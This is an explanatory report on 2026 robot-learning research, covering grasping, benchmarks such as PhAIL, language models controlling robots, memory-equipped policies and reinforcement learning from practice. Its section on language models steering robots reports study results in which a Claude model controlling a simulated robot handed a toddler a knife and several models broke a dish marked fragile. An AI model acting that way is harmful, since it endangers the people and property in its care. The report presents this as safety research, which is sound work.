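A 0.4 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs a grip of 4.9 newtons, or 9.8 newtons if the cup is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2. A robot that always grips with 6 newtons will drop the wet cup, and one that always grips with 15 may crush a paper cup. The dry and wet cups may look the same in a picture, but a touch sensor can detect the first slip, and a small controller in the hand can tighten the grip before the cup visibly moves.

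Cameras can make up for part of this. Yan and colleagues tested their policy, without adding sensors, on contact-heavy tasks with tolerances below a millimetre, including one in which the robot repaired its own gripper. A policy can learn what a well-aligned part looks like and how far the fingers close around it. But it can't detect a failed grip until the next model call, which may be too late if the robot is holding a full glass of water.

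### A leaderboard on real hardware

Demonstration videos are weak evidence of how often a policy works, so a useful test needs many trials and a fair comparison. In May, Positronic Robotics published such a test, the Physical AI Leaderboard, or *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026). An arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move objects one at a time from one bin to another. The objects are wooden spoons (long), towels (soft), scissors (hinged) and batteries (small).

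None of the four policies could do the job without extra training, so the company fine-tuned each on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work. Software chose the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. The operator could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. The analysis covers about 995 episodes, each with many pick-ups. In 396 of them, a person steered the same arm by remote control as a reference for comparison.

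PhAIL scores how long each item takes. It treats an item that the robot loses for good as taking infinitely long, and it caps every time at 240 seconds when averaging. If the robot places one spoon in 20 seconds and another in 40 and drops a third on the floor, its average is (20 + 40 + 240)/3 = 100 seconds. The robot's relative speed for each kind of object is the human's average time divided by the robot's, and the final score is the mean of these speeds over the four kinds.

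| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to the human | Episodes with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | Not given |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm, so the hardware does not explain the gap. The research institute Epoch AI gives a similar range for robots in general, 3 to 10 times slower. It does not consider speed the main bottleneck, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out.

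The ranking among the policies is less certain. The results for π0.5 and GR00T are statistically indistinguishable. GR00T places the most items within 30 seconds, 51% compared with 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT. But ACT is the most likely to beat the human to a placement, because it has more very quick successes. Arkhangelskiy also surveyed 13 earlier papers on robot policies, which typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and reported no confidence intervals. With 15 trials and a true success rate of 70%, the 95% interval is about ±23 percentage points, so a policy could easily look much better or worse than it is.

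PhAIL tests one arm on one kind of job, and Positronic used each developer's standard training recipe without tuning it. The scores therefore indicate what a buyer might get from these models without specialist work, but they are poor evidence of the best each model could do.

### Reliability over many tasks

A robot that clears a kitchen has to succeed many times in a row. If the tasks are independent and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, it completes n of them without a failure with probability pⁿ. For GR00T's 51% within 30 seconds, ten in a row would happen about once in 800 tries. A robot that could notice a failure and try again would do much better. If every attempt has the same chance, up to r attempts at each task raise its chance per task to 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, as with the software agent that had 16 attempts. The table gives the chance of completing all of ten tasks:

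| Success per attempt | One attempt each | Up to two attempts | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1% | 6% | 29% |
| 70% | 3% | 39% | 76% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one helps the robot with a 70% success rate more than raising that rate to 95% would. Retrying requires feedback, since the robot has to detect that its fingers closed on nothing or that the cup is still on the counter. It also takes time. At 70% per attempt, a robot that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1.43 attempts per task on average.

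Some failures leave nothing to retry. Let h be the probability that an attempt ends in a way the robot can't undo, such as a broken cup. If the robot keeps trying until it either succeeds or causes such a failure, it succeeds with probability

p / (p + h)

If each attempt has a 70% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of an irreversible mistake (h), the robot has a 93% chance of completing one task and a 50% chance of completing ten. Raising p to 90% increases the chance for ten tasks to only 58%, while lowering h to 1% and keeping p at 70% increases it to 87%. Once a robot can recover from a failed grasp, avoiding irreversible mistakes matters more than getting the grasp right the first time. PhAIL's scoring reflects this difference by adding some seconds for a slow recovery and up to 240 for a lost item.

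Real attempts are not independent, however. A policy that fails to see a transparent glass will probably miss it again when it retries. In the extreme case, a robot with a 70% success rate always succeeds at seven of the ten tasks and always fails at the other three, so retrying doesn't help. To recover, the robot must try something different, such as another angle or a slower approach.

Companies report much higher reliability than the PhAIL results show. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports an April claim by the company Generalist that its model had reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. At 99% per task, a robot would complete ten tasks in a row 90% of the time and a hundred in a row 37% of the time. Generalist chose its own tasks and trained for them, so its figure and PhAIL's can both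 be accurate.

### Language models that steer robots

General language models can also control robots, though their developers built them mainly for text, images and code. The oldest method gives the model a list of ready-made skills. *SayCan*, which Google researchers released in April 2022, used a language model to split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", which lower-level policies carried out. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* contrasts this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Given a picture, Astra can output the exact position that the gripper should move to next.

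The harness sends the model camera images and a description of the robot's coordinates. When the model outputs a position, ordinary software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there, and the motor controllers make the movement. The harness then takes another picture, so the model receives real feedback, but Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. If a job takes 60 movements and each needs five seconds of computing, the robot stands still for a total of five minutes.

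The model can avoid much of this waiting by writing a program that reads the camera, finds the object and corrects the movement many times a second without calling the model again. For example, a program for following a ball could turn the robot faster the further the ball is from the centre of the picture.

The model then writes and revises the program between runs, and the program responds to feedback during each run. The program can handle only situations that the model anticipated or corrected for after observing a failed run.

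Anthropic tested this method in Project Fetch, in which two teams of its employees had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. In the first test, in August 2025, neither team had robotics experience, and one could use Claude Opus 4.1. The model could not do the tasks by itself and got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. The model made three attempts, according to *AIがロボット犬を自律操作* (2026) on the Japanese trade site @IT. A person plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands.

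On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361, according to the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *La ciencia asegura que la IA se acerca demasiado rápido*. These tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting the camera and the laser distance sensor and writing a program to drive the robot. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball but could not push the ball accurately back to the start, which was the step that depended most on physical feedback. A beach ball veers away when pushed slightly off centre, so the program has to keep noticing the change and repositioning the robot. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this step.

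The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. The median time was 16.6 minutes and the average cost was $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and an average cost of $12.72. The cost per success fell from about $329 to $12.72 without any change to the weights. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but a gap this large in the success rate would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Sending several commands at once is action chunking, so it helps for the same reason action chunks do.

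On November 25, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a larger test, in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and keeps only its notes and code. The benchmark then scores it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

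GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, scored highest of the nine models, with 71.0 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages, but they were poor at grasping. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot used its palms without closing its fingers. In an extra task, seven models broke a dish that the instructions described as fragile.

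Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models above every specialised robot policy. Playground combines many benchmarks into a rating in which

odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark = 10^(lead / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0, the best policy of October 2024, by about 800 points, which means the odds are about 100 to 1 that it does better than π0. The odds reflect how often a policy does better, not by how much, so a policy that always did slightly better than its rival would have even higher odds. On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully finished one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task.

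The source of the recent gains is unclear. Models that are better at programming usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 language models. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict. Playground suggests that developers have started to train their models for robots, but notes that public results cannot show this.

Good answers about a situation don't guarantee good behaviour in it either. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed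 the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often such mistakes would happen in homes. The results suggest that perception is a weak point when a language model's only information about a room comes from pictures.

### New objects and new rooms

RT-2 caused excitement because its abilities went beyond its training. It could handle objects it had never seen and work in new kitchens, and it found the photograph of Taylor Swift even though no robot demonstration had included her. Later policies have kept some of this flexibility in recognising things, but they perform worse when the movement or the layout of the workspace is new.

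Small changes to the set-up can affect results more than the choice of model. When the PhAIL team moved the camera and the bins from the same side to opposite sides, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between GR00T and π0.5. All four PhAIL policies were also tested on the same four kinds of object they had trained on, so their scores don't measure how well they handle new ones. The kitchen robot would face such changes whenever its owner moved a lamp or bought new cups.

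NVIDIA points out that most simulated benchmarks take their training data and test scenes from the same visual source. A policy that does well on them may only have memorised the set-up.

The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at RoboDojo, an academic benchmark whose simulated part has 42 tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led it, ahead of specialised policies such as π0.5. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised policies had the opposite strengths, so a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. According to Playground, the leading policy's results on precision tasks had improved sharply by November, after a year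 without measurable progress.

The contrast suggests that a kitchen robot might need both a large model to understand an unusual request and a small one to handle the drawer. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot that depended on it would need a local model in case the internet connection failed. Some researchers expect one large model to do both jobs eventually. *Robots Still Suck*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that roboticists at the field's main conference in November 2026 still disagreed about how to reach general-purpose robots. It found the year's gains real but hard for a non-expert to notice.

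Robots also run into conditions that no benchmark included. A robot from Fauna Robotics, which Amazon now owns, could walk on almost any surface but tripped on a thick, high-friction carpet, so the company bought several carpets to practise on. A robot's body can also change. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

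## Experiments on robots that remember

A robot that corrects its movements well can still fail because it has no record of what happened a minute ago. Most general-purpose vision-language-action models choose their actions from a single image or less than a second of video, according to *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu et al., 2026). During 2026, several groups added memory to such models and compared them with versions without it.

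### Why one picture is often not enough

Developers left memory out mainly to keep the models fast. Encoding images already slows them, and each past frame slows them further. A policy that sees its own history can also wrongly learn to copy its previous action, which can work well in training because the next action in a demonstration usually resembles the last one. Older benchmarks gave developers little reason to accept these drawbacks, because a policy could pass most of the tasks using only the current view.

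A robot can't choose the right action from the current picture alone when two different histories lead to the same picture but call for different actions. *HIDE*, a set of 15 simulated tasks in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), covers three kinds of such cases, which are counting repetitions, recalling an earlier state and tracking progress through a job. For example, a coffee grinder looks much the same after two scoops as after three, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not it holds the corkscrew, and a wet plate may still need soap or only a rinse.

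In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) found that a strong policy without memory did no better than guessing on two tasks. When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, the policy opened the right drawer 25% of the time. It correctly decided whether to add another scoop of coffee 50% of the time.

### RoboMME, a benchmark that requires memory

*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 16 simulated tabletop tasks that a robot cannot solve from the current view alone. The robot must count in four tasks, find covered objects in four, pick out an object indicated earlier in four, and imitate a movement from a video in four. The researchers added 14 kinds of memory to π0.5 and tested each on 50 episodes per task.

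Without memory, π0.5 succeeded in 17.9% of episodes. The best version with memory, which sampled frames evenly from the episode so far, reached 44.5%. People reached 90.5%, but they only chose the next step from a list while software carried it out perfectly, so their score measures memory and reasoning but not motor skill.

In another test, the simulator gave the policy the correct next step and the object's position in the image, and the policy succeeded in 84.1% of episodes. Most failures without this help therefore came from not knowing what to do or where to do it. Peg insertion was an exception, with 15.6% success even with perfect instructions.

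No design was best at everything. Written descriptions of the current step worked well for counting, while stored frames worked better for timing and for copying movements. On a real arm, with ten trials on each of four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 40 trials, the best design with written steps in 19, and the best design with frames in 25. The difference between 19 and 25 is too small to rank those two designs, but the one with frames succeeded in 8 of the 10 trials of drawing a pattern, compared with 2 for the one with written steps.

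### Recent video and a written summary

Physical Intelligence and its academic partners published MEM in March 2026. It combines both kinds of record and assigns them to two policies:

1. A high-level policy receives the current picture, the job and a written summary of what has happened so far.
2. It writes the next instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and an updated summary.
3. A low-level policy receives that instruction and recent video, and produces an action chunk.

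The video covers up to 54 seconds, in 18 frames. To keep it affordable, the encoder avoids comparing every image patch with every other. If a video has K frames of n patches each, a full comparison takes about n²K² operations. MEM's encoder compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames, which takes

K n² + n K²

operations in those layers. With 6 frames of 1,000 patches, that is 6 million instead of 36 million. The encoder then passes on only the tokens for the current frame, so the rest of the model handles no more tokens than it would without memory. This keeps the delay within the few hundred milliseconds that the robot can tolerate.

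The summary discards much more. It shortens "a light green bowl, a dark blue bowl and a bright yellow bowl" to "three bowls", and it usually omits failed attempts. Omitting failures helps because training demonstrations seldom contain the same failure several times in a row. When the researchers kept a full list of past instructions instead, repeated failures produced lists unlike any in training, and the robot did much worse.

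With both parts, the robot cleaned kitchens and set out ingredients in jobs that required up to 15 minutes of memory. Each task or recipe had ten trials. Removing either part lowered performance. Without the video, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and never stop.

The video also let the robot change its approach after a mistake. After fine-tuning on human corrections, it adjusted its grip when it missed a chopstick and tried the other side when a fridge door would not open. A robot that failed to pull open the sticking drawer might likewise try lifting it. But the failed pull would be gone from the video within a minute, and the summary would probably not include it. MEM also keeps no memory after the episode ends, and Torne and colleagues leave memory across weeks or months to future work.

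### One compressed state and a few chosen frames

*Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the robot company Magiclab, splits the record differently. One stream is a recurrent network that reads every third frame, updates a fixed-size state and compresses the history into a single token. During training, the network had to predict how far the task had progressed and reconstruct features of earlier images, so the token carries information about the current stage. The other stream scores past frames for relevance to the task and keeps those above a threshold, with 16 tokens for each.

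The first stream stays the same size but loses visual detail. The second keeps detail from the frames it selects and discards the others. It needs more computation as it keeps more frames, and it has to score a longer history as the episode continues.

The researchers trained four policies on the same 400 demonstrations and gave each 30 trials on each of four real-robot tasks:

| Task | No memory | Evenly sampled frames | Dual-Stream Memory |
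|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object three times | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Swing an object twice | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Pick objects in the demonstrated order | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Follow a cup through three swaps | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| **Average** | **15.0%** | **37.5%** | **62.5%** |

The fourth policy, another design that compresses history, averaged 31.7%. The lead of 62.5% over 37.5% is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But nearly all of it comes from the two counting tasks. On the cup task, Dual-Stream Memory did about one standard error worse than evenly sampled frames. Retrieving a frame that shows the object under the left cup doesn't help much if the cups have moved since. The robot has to track the cup hiding the object from frame to frame, which neither stream does explicitly.

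### Keeping the video itself

All these designs select what to keep before anyone knows what the robot will need, as Alice must in the proof about memory bounds. Yin and colleagues call this write-time commitment. Their policy, SimpleMemVLA, avoids it for the most recent minute by giving the model the video of that minute directly.

The real robot samples its head camera twice a second, so a minute of history contains at most 120 frames. A typical 60-second history uses about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens that the model can take. The model reads the frames with their timestamps and writes one sentence about the current step. The network's internal activations for that sentence then guide the part that generates the movement.

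Processing a minute of video from scratch for each decision took 1.02 seconds on a data-centre processor. Since consecutive decisions share most of their video, the software processes the shared part while the robot carries out its current chunk of actions. This cut the delay to 0.68 seconds, compared with about 0.65 for the same model with one frame. A cup sliding at half a metre a second moves 34 cm in 0.68 seconds, but using a minute of video instead of one frame adds less than 2 cm to that distance.

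The results on RoboMME improved sharply:

| Policy | Counting | Covered objects | Objects indicated earlier | Imitating a movement | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| π0.5 with evenly sampled frames | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Dual-Stream Memory | 70.8% | 27.8% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 91.5% | 96.0% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 88.3% |
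| People choosing the steps | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

SimpleMemVLA uses a different base model from the versions of π0.5 and trains on written descriptions of each step, so memory does not explain the whole gap between them. To isolate the effect of memory, Yin and colleagues rebuilt three older designs on their own model. Retrieval reached 31.5%, compression 22.6% and a recurrent state 20.6%. This comparison is fairer, but their retrieval version used only eight evenly spaced frames without timestamps, so its score is weak evidence of how a trained retriever like Magiclab's would perform.

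They also edited the video to check that the policy relied on it. When they masked one completed pick-up, the policy counted one fewer pick-up and picked up the object again. When they replaced a magenta cue with a red one, the robot reached for the red block. Masking irrelevant frames had no effect.

On a real two-armed robot, SimpleMemVLA succeeded in 35 of 60 trials at finding blocks under covers and in 28 of 40 at returning a block to its starting place. Most failures came from poor grasps. After dropping a cover, the policy could still identify which covers hid which blocks.

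The design discards everything older than its window, and in simulation the model failed the block-covering task once the covering had left the window. The window could be longer. In a test of delay alone, the researchers fed the model an artificial 45-minute history, which took 32.1 seconds to process from scratch and 1.18 seconds with the shared part prepared in advance. The robot performed no task with this history, which nearly filled the model's context.

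In *Memory as Plans*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) limit the delay by using the robot's memory less often. Their system stores eight frames from each completed step and uses them only to plan the next step. The part that moves the robot receives the plan and the current view, so its delay stays roughly constant as the history grows. The system succeeded in 78.0% of trials on real-robot tasks.

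### Steps are not seconds

A recurrent memory usually updates once per observation, however much time has passed. If a policy learns to act 75 observations after a signal, it acts after 7.5 seconds at ten observations a second and after 15 seconds at five. The observation rate can change in use, for instance when the model runs more slowly than usual.

In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation how a change in observation rate affects a robot's memory. The robot saw a brief signal and had to cross a passage 6 to 9 seconds later. The researchers trained policies at ten observations a second and tested them at five. The success rate with a standard recurrent memory fell from 92.0% to 4.0%. Adding the measured time between observations as an input barely helped (5.3%), because that time had never varied in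 training.

Their alternative, Temporal Flow Policy, builds time into the update:

new memory = k × old memory + (1 − k) × candidate, where k = exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the time since the last observation, the candidate is what the network would store now, and τ sets how quickly the memory changes. If τ stays at 5 seconds and the candidate doesn't change, 82% of the old memory remains after one second, whether the robot made ten observations or five. If k were instead fixed at the value that leaves 82% after ten observations, five observations would leave 90%.

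This version scored 97.3% at the original rate and 96.7% at half that rate. The robot acted too late when the researchers halved the intervals reported to the policy, and too early when they doubled them. Another recurrent design with time built into its update also handled the lower rate in this task, though it did worse on average across all tasks.

On a real arm, Temporal Flow Policy raised π0.5's success rate from 26% to 76% over five tasks with 20 trials each. One task was to steep tea for 3 seconds, give or take half a second. Because the comparison policy had no memory, these trials do not separate the benefit of measuring time from the benefit of remembering. The waits were also much shorter than, for example, the hour a pan might be left to soak.

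### From minutes to weeks

Longer experiments have involved less demanding manipulation or taken place in simulation. *MessyMem* (2026) tested a memory system for a mobile robot on 25 consecutive tasks lasting more than three hours. The system made 80.0% of the possible progress, 28.9 percentage points more than the best rival memory, and retrieved useful evidence from over an hour earlier. *Learning to Live* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, used 24 hours of video from a real robot. A small model selected new events to store, and the system answered everyday questions about the day. The researchers replayed the recording, so the robot never acted on those memories, and they describe the test as a case study of limited scale.

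In *NavHarness* (2026), a simulated robot toured each of 36 houses ten times over simulated days and had to work out where it was at the start of each tour. Its success rate rose from 72.8% to 80.5% when it condensed its experience into long-term notes in addition to keeping maps and task records. The longest test, in Wang and Srivastava's *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), ran for 50 simulated days.

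| Experiment | How far back the memory had to reach | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | About 3 to 9 seconds in the timing tasks | Acting at the right moment |
| Dai and colleagues | Within 1,300 steps, or 26 to 87 seconds at 15 to 50 steps a second | Tabletop tasks |
| Yin and colleagues | Up to 60 seconds on the real robot | Finding and returning blocks |
| Wang and colleagues | Within one attempt at a task | Counting and following objects |
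| Torne and colleagues | Up to 15 minutes | Cleaning and preparing food |
| *MessyMem* | Over an hour | A series of household-scale tasks |
| *Learning to Live* | Up to 24 hours of recorded video | Answering questions |
| *NavHarness* | Several simulated days | Finding the way |
| Wang and Srivastava | Up to 50 simulated days | Finding objects |

Wang and Srivastava's test comes closest to the question of where the cups are. In their simulated homes, one resident fell ill on day 14, which moved objects such as glasses to the bedroom. The resident recovered ten days later and fell ill again on day 32. Nobody told the robot about the illness, and it could look in up to three rooms for each object.

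In the main 31-day test, a simple rule that kept every room where the robot had seen an object, newest first, was right on its first choice of room 82.1% of the time. Two systems in which a language model kept only written summaries scored 77.0% and 76.0%. Giving a language model the raw sightings raised its score to about 85%, and adding summaries made no measurable difference. Full histories also did well against dedicated memory in the tests on software agents.

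The second illness showed a weakness in the summaries. On objects that changed rooms, the simple rule's accuracy fell by 59 points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 on the first day of the second. One summary system's accuracy fell by 51 points and then 48. Its notes recorded where the glass had gone, but none of the 426 relevant notes from the summary-writing systems mentioned that anyone was sick. These figures come from three homes with at most 11 relevant questions a day in each, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

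Controlled comparisons over days or weeks therefore exist for finding rooms and objects in simulation. None of these experiments compared a physical arm using something it learned on an earlier day with the same arm without that memory. Real robots have run for long enough to make such a test possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the STRANDS project recorded 104 days of autonomous operation over four deployments, an average of 26 days each. The survey cites this as evidence of sustained service, while most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes. Testing whether the kitchen robot can hear on Monday where the cups go and put them there on Thursday would take at least three days.

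## Experiments on robots that improve from their own attempts

Even if a robot remembers that a drawer sticks, its policy usually has to change before the robot gets better at opening it. The most useful training data is a record of the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained large vision-language-action models on such records. Two companies instead reported models that can copy a new task from a single demonstration without any change to the weights.

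### One round of practice

Most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a company announcement, explains why that is rarely enough. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound. The robot therefore needs training on the situations it gets itself into. Copying its own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so the training also has to separate the actions that helped from those that did not.

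For the sticking drawer, one round of practice would go as follows:

1. **Attempt:** The robot pulls the drawer with its current policy and records the pictures, joint positions and commands.
2. **Outcome label:** A person or a program marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
3. **Value estimate:** A second network, the value function, learns from the labelled attempts to predict how well things will go from any given moment.
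4. **Policy update:** Training makes the actions that improved the prediction more likely.
5. **Reset:** Someone closes the drawer and puts the cutlery back.

The value function is necessary because the label comes only at the end of an attempt. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to lock a portafilter, the handle that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot's mistake was grasping the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier. A good value function drops at the grasp, so training discourages the grasp rather than the insertion.

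People do much of the work in these experiments. They give the first demonstrations, judge the outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes take over during an attempt to show the robot how to recover.

### How RECAP labels actions

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, RECAP, a method Physical Intelligence used to train a model of about 5 billion weights. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second, with a large penalty for failure and nothing extra for success. The value of a moment is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until the robot succeeds.

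The method then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next 50 steps:

advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value after 50 steps − value now

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps to open the drawer. If it predicts 330 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If it predicts 380, the advantage is −30, so the robot has wasted 30 of the 50 steps.

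RECAP turns this number into the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and adds it to the policy's input during training. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data in each round counted as positive. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow. Actions from human corrections always counted as positive. The policy trains on all the data, but in use it always receives the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions in that data.

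Keeping bad actions in the training data seems to help. The researchers gave the same laundry data to two older methods, one that gives little weight to poor actions and one based on PPO. Robots trained with either method completed far fewer items per hour than those trained with RECAP.

### What the robots gained

The baseline below is the same model trained only on demonstrations. The paper gives the number of attempts but not the hours, so the fourth column estimates hours by multiplying the number of attempts by the time limit used for scoring. This estimate excludes resets and is probably too high, because many attempts end early.

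| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Robot time at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 attempts, no corrections | 33 hours | About 50% more items per hour, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 attempts, 287 with corrections | 102 hours | More than twice as many items per hour, about half the failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, 429 with corrections | 47 hours | More than twice as many drinks per hour, success above 90% |
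| Assemble and label boxes | 600 s | 1,200 attempts, 720 with corrections | 320 hours | Twice as many boxes per hour, success about 90% for folding and for labelling |

The varied laundry included 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

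The company's two accounts of the espresso task are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, failures fell by about half and success ended above 90%, which implies a starting success rate of about 80% or higher. The announcement claims the success rate more than doubled, so it must have started below 50%.

Another test used a T-shirt that the earlier policy often folded with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. According to the paper, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same test. The ordinary T-shirt task is clearer evidence that a robot can improve by practice alone.

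Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours and another folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen. A third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The company chose what to film, and Construction Physics advises taking such demonstrations "with a large grain of salt". The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, but reviewers do not normally repeat robot experiments.

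RECAP works in batches. Engineers collect attempts, retrain the model and load it back onto the robots, and the weights stay fixed between rounds. Each round starts again from the general pretrained model and uses all the data for the task so far, because the researchers found that this kept the model from drifting. The espresso model was a specialist trained separately from the laundry model, so these experiments do not test whether a robot forgets one task when it learns another.

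### Smaller networks that learn within hours

Robots were learning from real-world practice long before vision-language-action models existed. Google's QT-Opt, from 2018, learned to grasp from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Later systems needed far less practice. HIL-SERL (2024) combined a few demonstrations with live human corrections and could, within hours, learn tasks that involve careful contact. But it trained a small policy for each task, so it lacked the broad skills of a large pretrained model.

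Several methods from 2026 try to get both. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) first adapted a large model to a task with a few demonstrations and then froze it. An extra network compresses the large model's internal activations into one short list of numbers, the RL token. Two small networks take this list as input and learn during practice. One estimates the value of an action chunk, and the other adjusts the chunk that the large model proposes, with a penalty for straying too far from the proposal.

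The researchers tested this on fastening a screw, tightening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The robots practiced for minutes to a few hours, and a person still judged every attempt. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robots did the hardest parts of the tasks up to three times faster. On one task, the robot was faster than an expert operating it by remote control.

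In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) also trained a small network to edit a large model's actions. Their robots learned to plug in a string of lights, knock a pool ball into a pocket and put a flower into a wine bottle. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the method so that the small network uses the newest image to edit the action just before the robot moves. The robot can then respond to changes that happen while the large model is still computing.

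Other groups changed how the large model learns. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) argues that RECAP relies on one short label and that the rest of the input can dilute its influence. It instead trains the policy towards the better of two action chunks and away from the worse. After the robots had practised four two-handed tasks for three rounds, the researchers measured success over 100 attempts for each of three training runs, far more than is common in the field.

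In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the training signal came from a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The best alternative, π0.5, reached 61.4% without reinforcement learning.

Robots may also be able to learn from imperfect attempts without reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence released a newer model, π0.7, in April 2026. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.7 receives information about each recorded episode and pictures of intermediate goals, which let it benefit from lower-quality data that would otherwise make it worse.

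### What a thousand attempts cost

A thousand attempts at one minute each take 16.7 hours of robot time. That figure assumes that every drawer closes itself and no robot ever breaks down. A more complete estimate is

robot-hours = attempts × (minutes per attempt + minutes per reset) / (60 × share of time the robot works)

If a reset also takes a minute and the robot is out of action 10% of the time, a thousand attempts take 37 hours. Spreading them over several robots shortens the wait, but it does not reduce the human work:

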